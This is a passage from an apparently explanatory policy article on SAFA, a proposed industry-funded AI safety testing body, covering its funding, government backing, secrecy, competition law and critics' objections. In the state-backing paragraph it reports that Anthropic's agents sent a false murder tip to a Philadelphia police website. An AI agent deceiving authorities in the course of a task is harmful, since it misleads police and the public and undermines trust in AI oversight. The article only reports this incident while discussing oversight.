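Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, propose a remedy for both problems. Developers would sign a single agreement committing them to several years of funding and guaranteed access to their models, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either. At present, evaluators get access one release at a time, at the company's discretion. Nguyen and colleagues would also fund the writing of safety standards entirely from outside the AI industry, and use the developers' money for shared testing tools. A developer that left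 would then damage the tools but have less influence over the standards.

**State backing.** The White House told the three companies to agree among themselves before it got further involved, so an agreement might bring some support later. Officials can also pressure developers without a new law. In October, after Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent a false tip about a murder to a Philadelphia police website, the White House said notification was "not optional". If officials accepted reports in SAFA's format, members would have a practical reason to follow its reporting rules.

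The government may also want some results kept secret. Nguyen and colleagues warn that tests of unreleased models will produce information that matters to national security, and that a body with access to every developer's models would be a prime target for spies. If SAFA discovered that a model could help build a weapon, it might need officials' permission before telling the other members. They could then wait much longer to hear about it than they would for an ordinary jailbreak.

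Competition law leaves SAFA free to publish test methods and probably to certify auditors. If three companies wrote the rules by themselves, they would struggle to show the balance of interests that a standards body needs for the fullest legal protection. The board that Hassabis described, with an independent majority and open-source representatives, would make that balance easier to show. He also suggested that the body could coordinate a slowdown, but doing so without government involvement would be much riskier legally, and the lawsuit over the September statements will make the founders even more cautious.

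### What supporters and critics are judging

Many of the people who praised Hassabis's plan were discussing a version with federal oversight and a route to compulsory tests, not SAFA as later reported. Musk called the July essay "a good starting point for discussions", and Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman supported it. SAFA would keep some of that version's advantages. As an industry-funded body, it could pay enough to hire good testers, and it could replace an outdated test in weeks, while changing a law might take years.

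Robinson objects to letting companies police themselves because "this is no substitute for hard law". He expects very serious safety problems soon and thinks the Accord leaves companies a lot of freedom. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, adds that companies can put pressure on both their internal teams and the evaluators they hire. These criticisms apply to SAFA too, although certification might protect outside evaluators better than the Accord does.

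Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, says that self-regulation has consistently failed, but the record in other industries is mixed. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, probably reduced accidents, but chemical companies lose money when their own plants explode. The nuclear industry's inspectors found real problems at the Peach Bottom plant, though only a public regulator could close it. SAFA would have no regulator behind it, and much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people outside the company.

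Dave Karpf, a critic of technology companies, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) he objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. A joint slowdown could preserve such a lead. Karpf grants that Amodei's motives may be sincere, but a rival that is behind still has good reason to ask who would decide when the slowdown ends.

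Yoshua Bengio's demand for a roadmap to compulsory rules addresses a weakness in Hassabis's original plan. The tests would become binding once they were "effective and robust", but Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that. Nguyen and colleagues think the science of testing is still immature. Models quickly reach the top score on a test, results often come without a margin of error, and a certificate provides little information about a system that keeps changing. Developers could accurately cite each of these problems to argue for keeping the tests voluntary for another year.

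A roadmap could reverse the burden of proof by making tests compulsory after a set period, such as 18 months, unless a public agency found them too unreliable. Bengio also wants independent audits of whether companies have met the standards. Nguyen and colleagues recommend certifying a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single test result. This makes sense for models that change often, but the chemical industry's certificates also covered processes, and researchers found no measurable effect on emissions or accidents.

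All three founders have asked for some form of government regulation. Hassabis wants tests to become compulsory, OpenAI's Chris Lehane has called for a regulatory body, and Amodei's November essay outlines a law that would include audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Members may therefore see SAFA as temporary. If they expect a new agency to replace it and ignore its records, they will have less reason to obey it as the change approaches. But they could benefit from keeping a clean record from the start if they expect SAFA to gain legal powers, as the electricity industry's council did in 2005.
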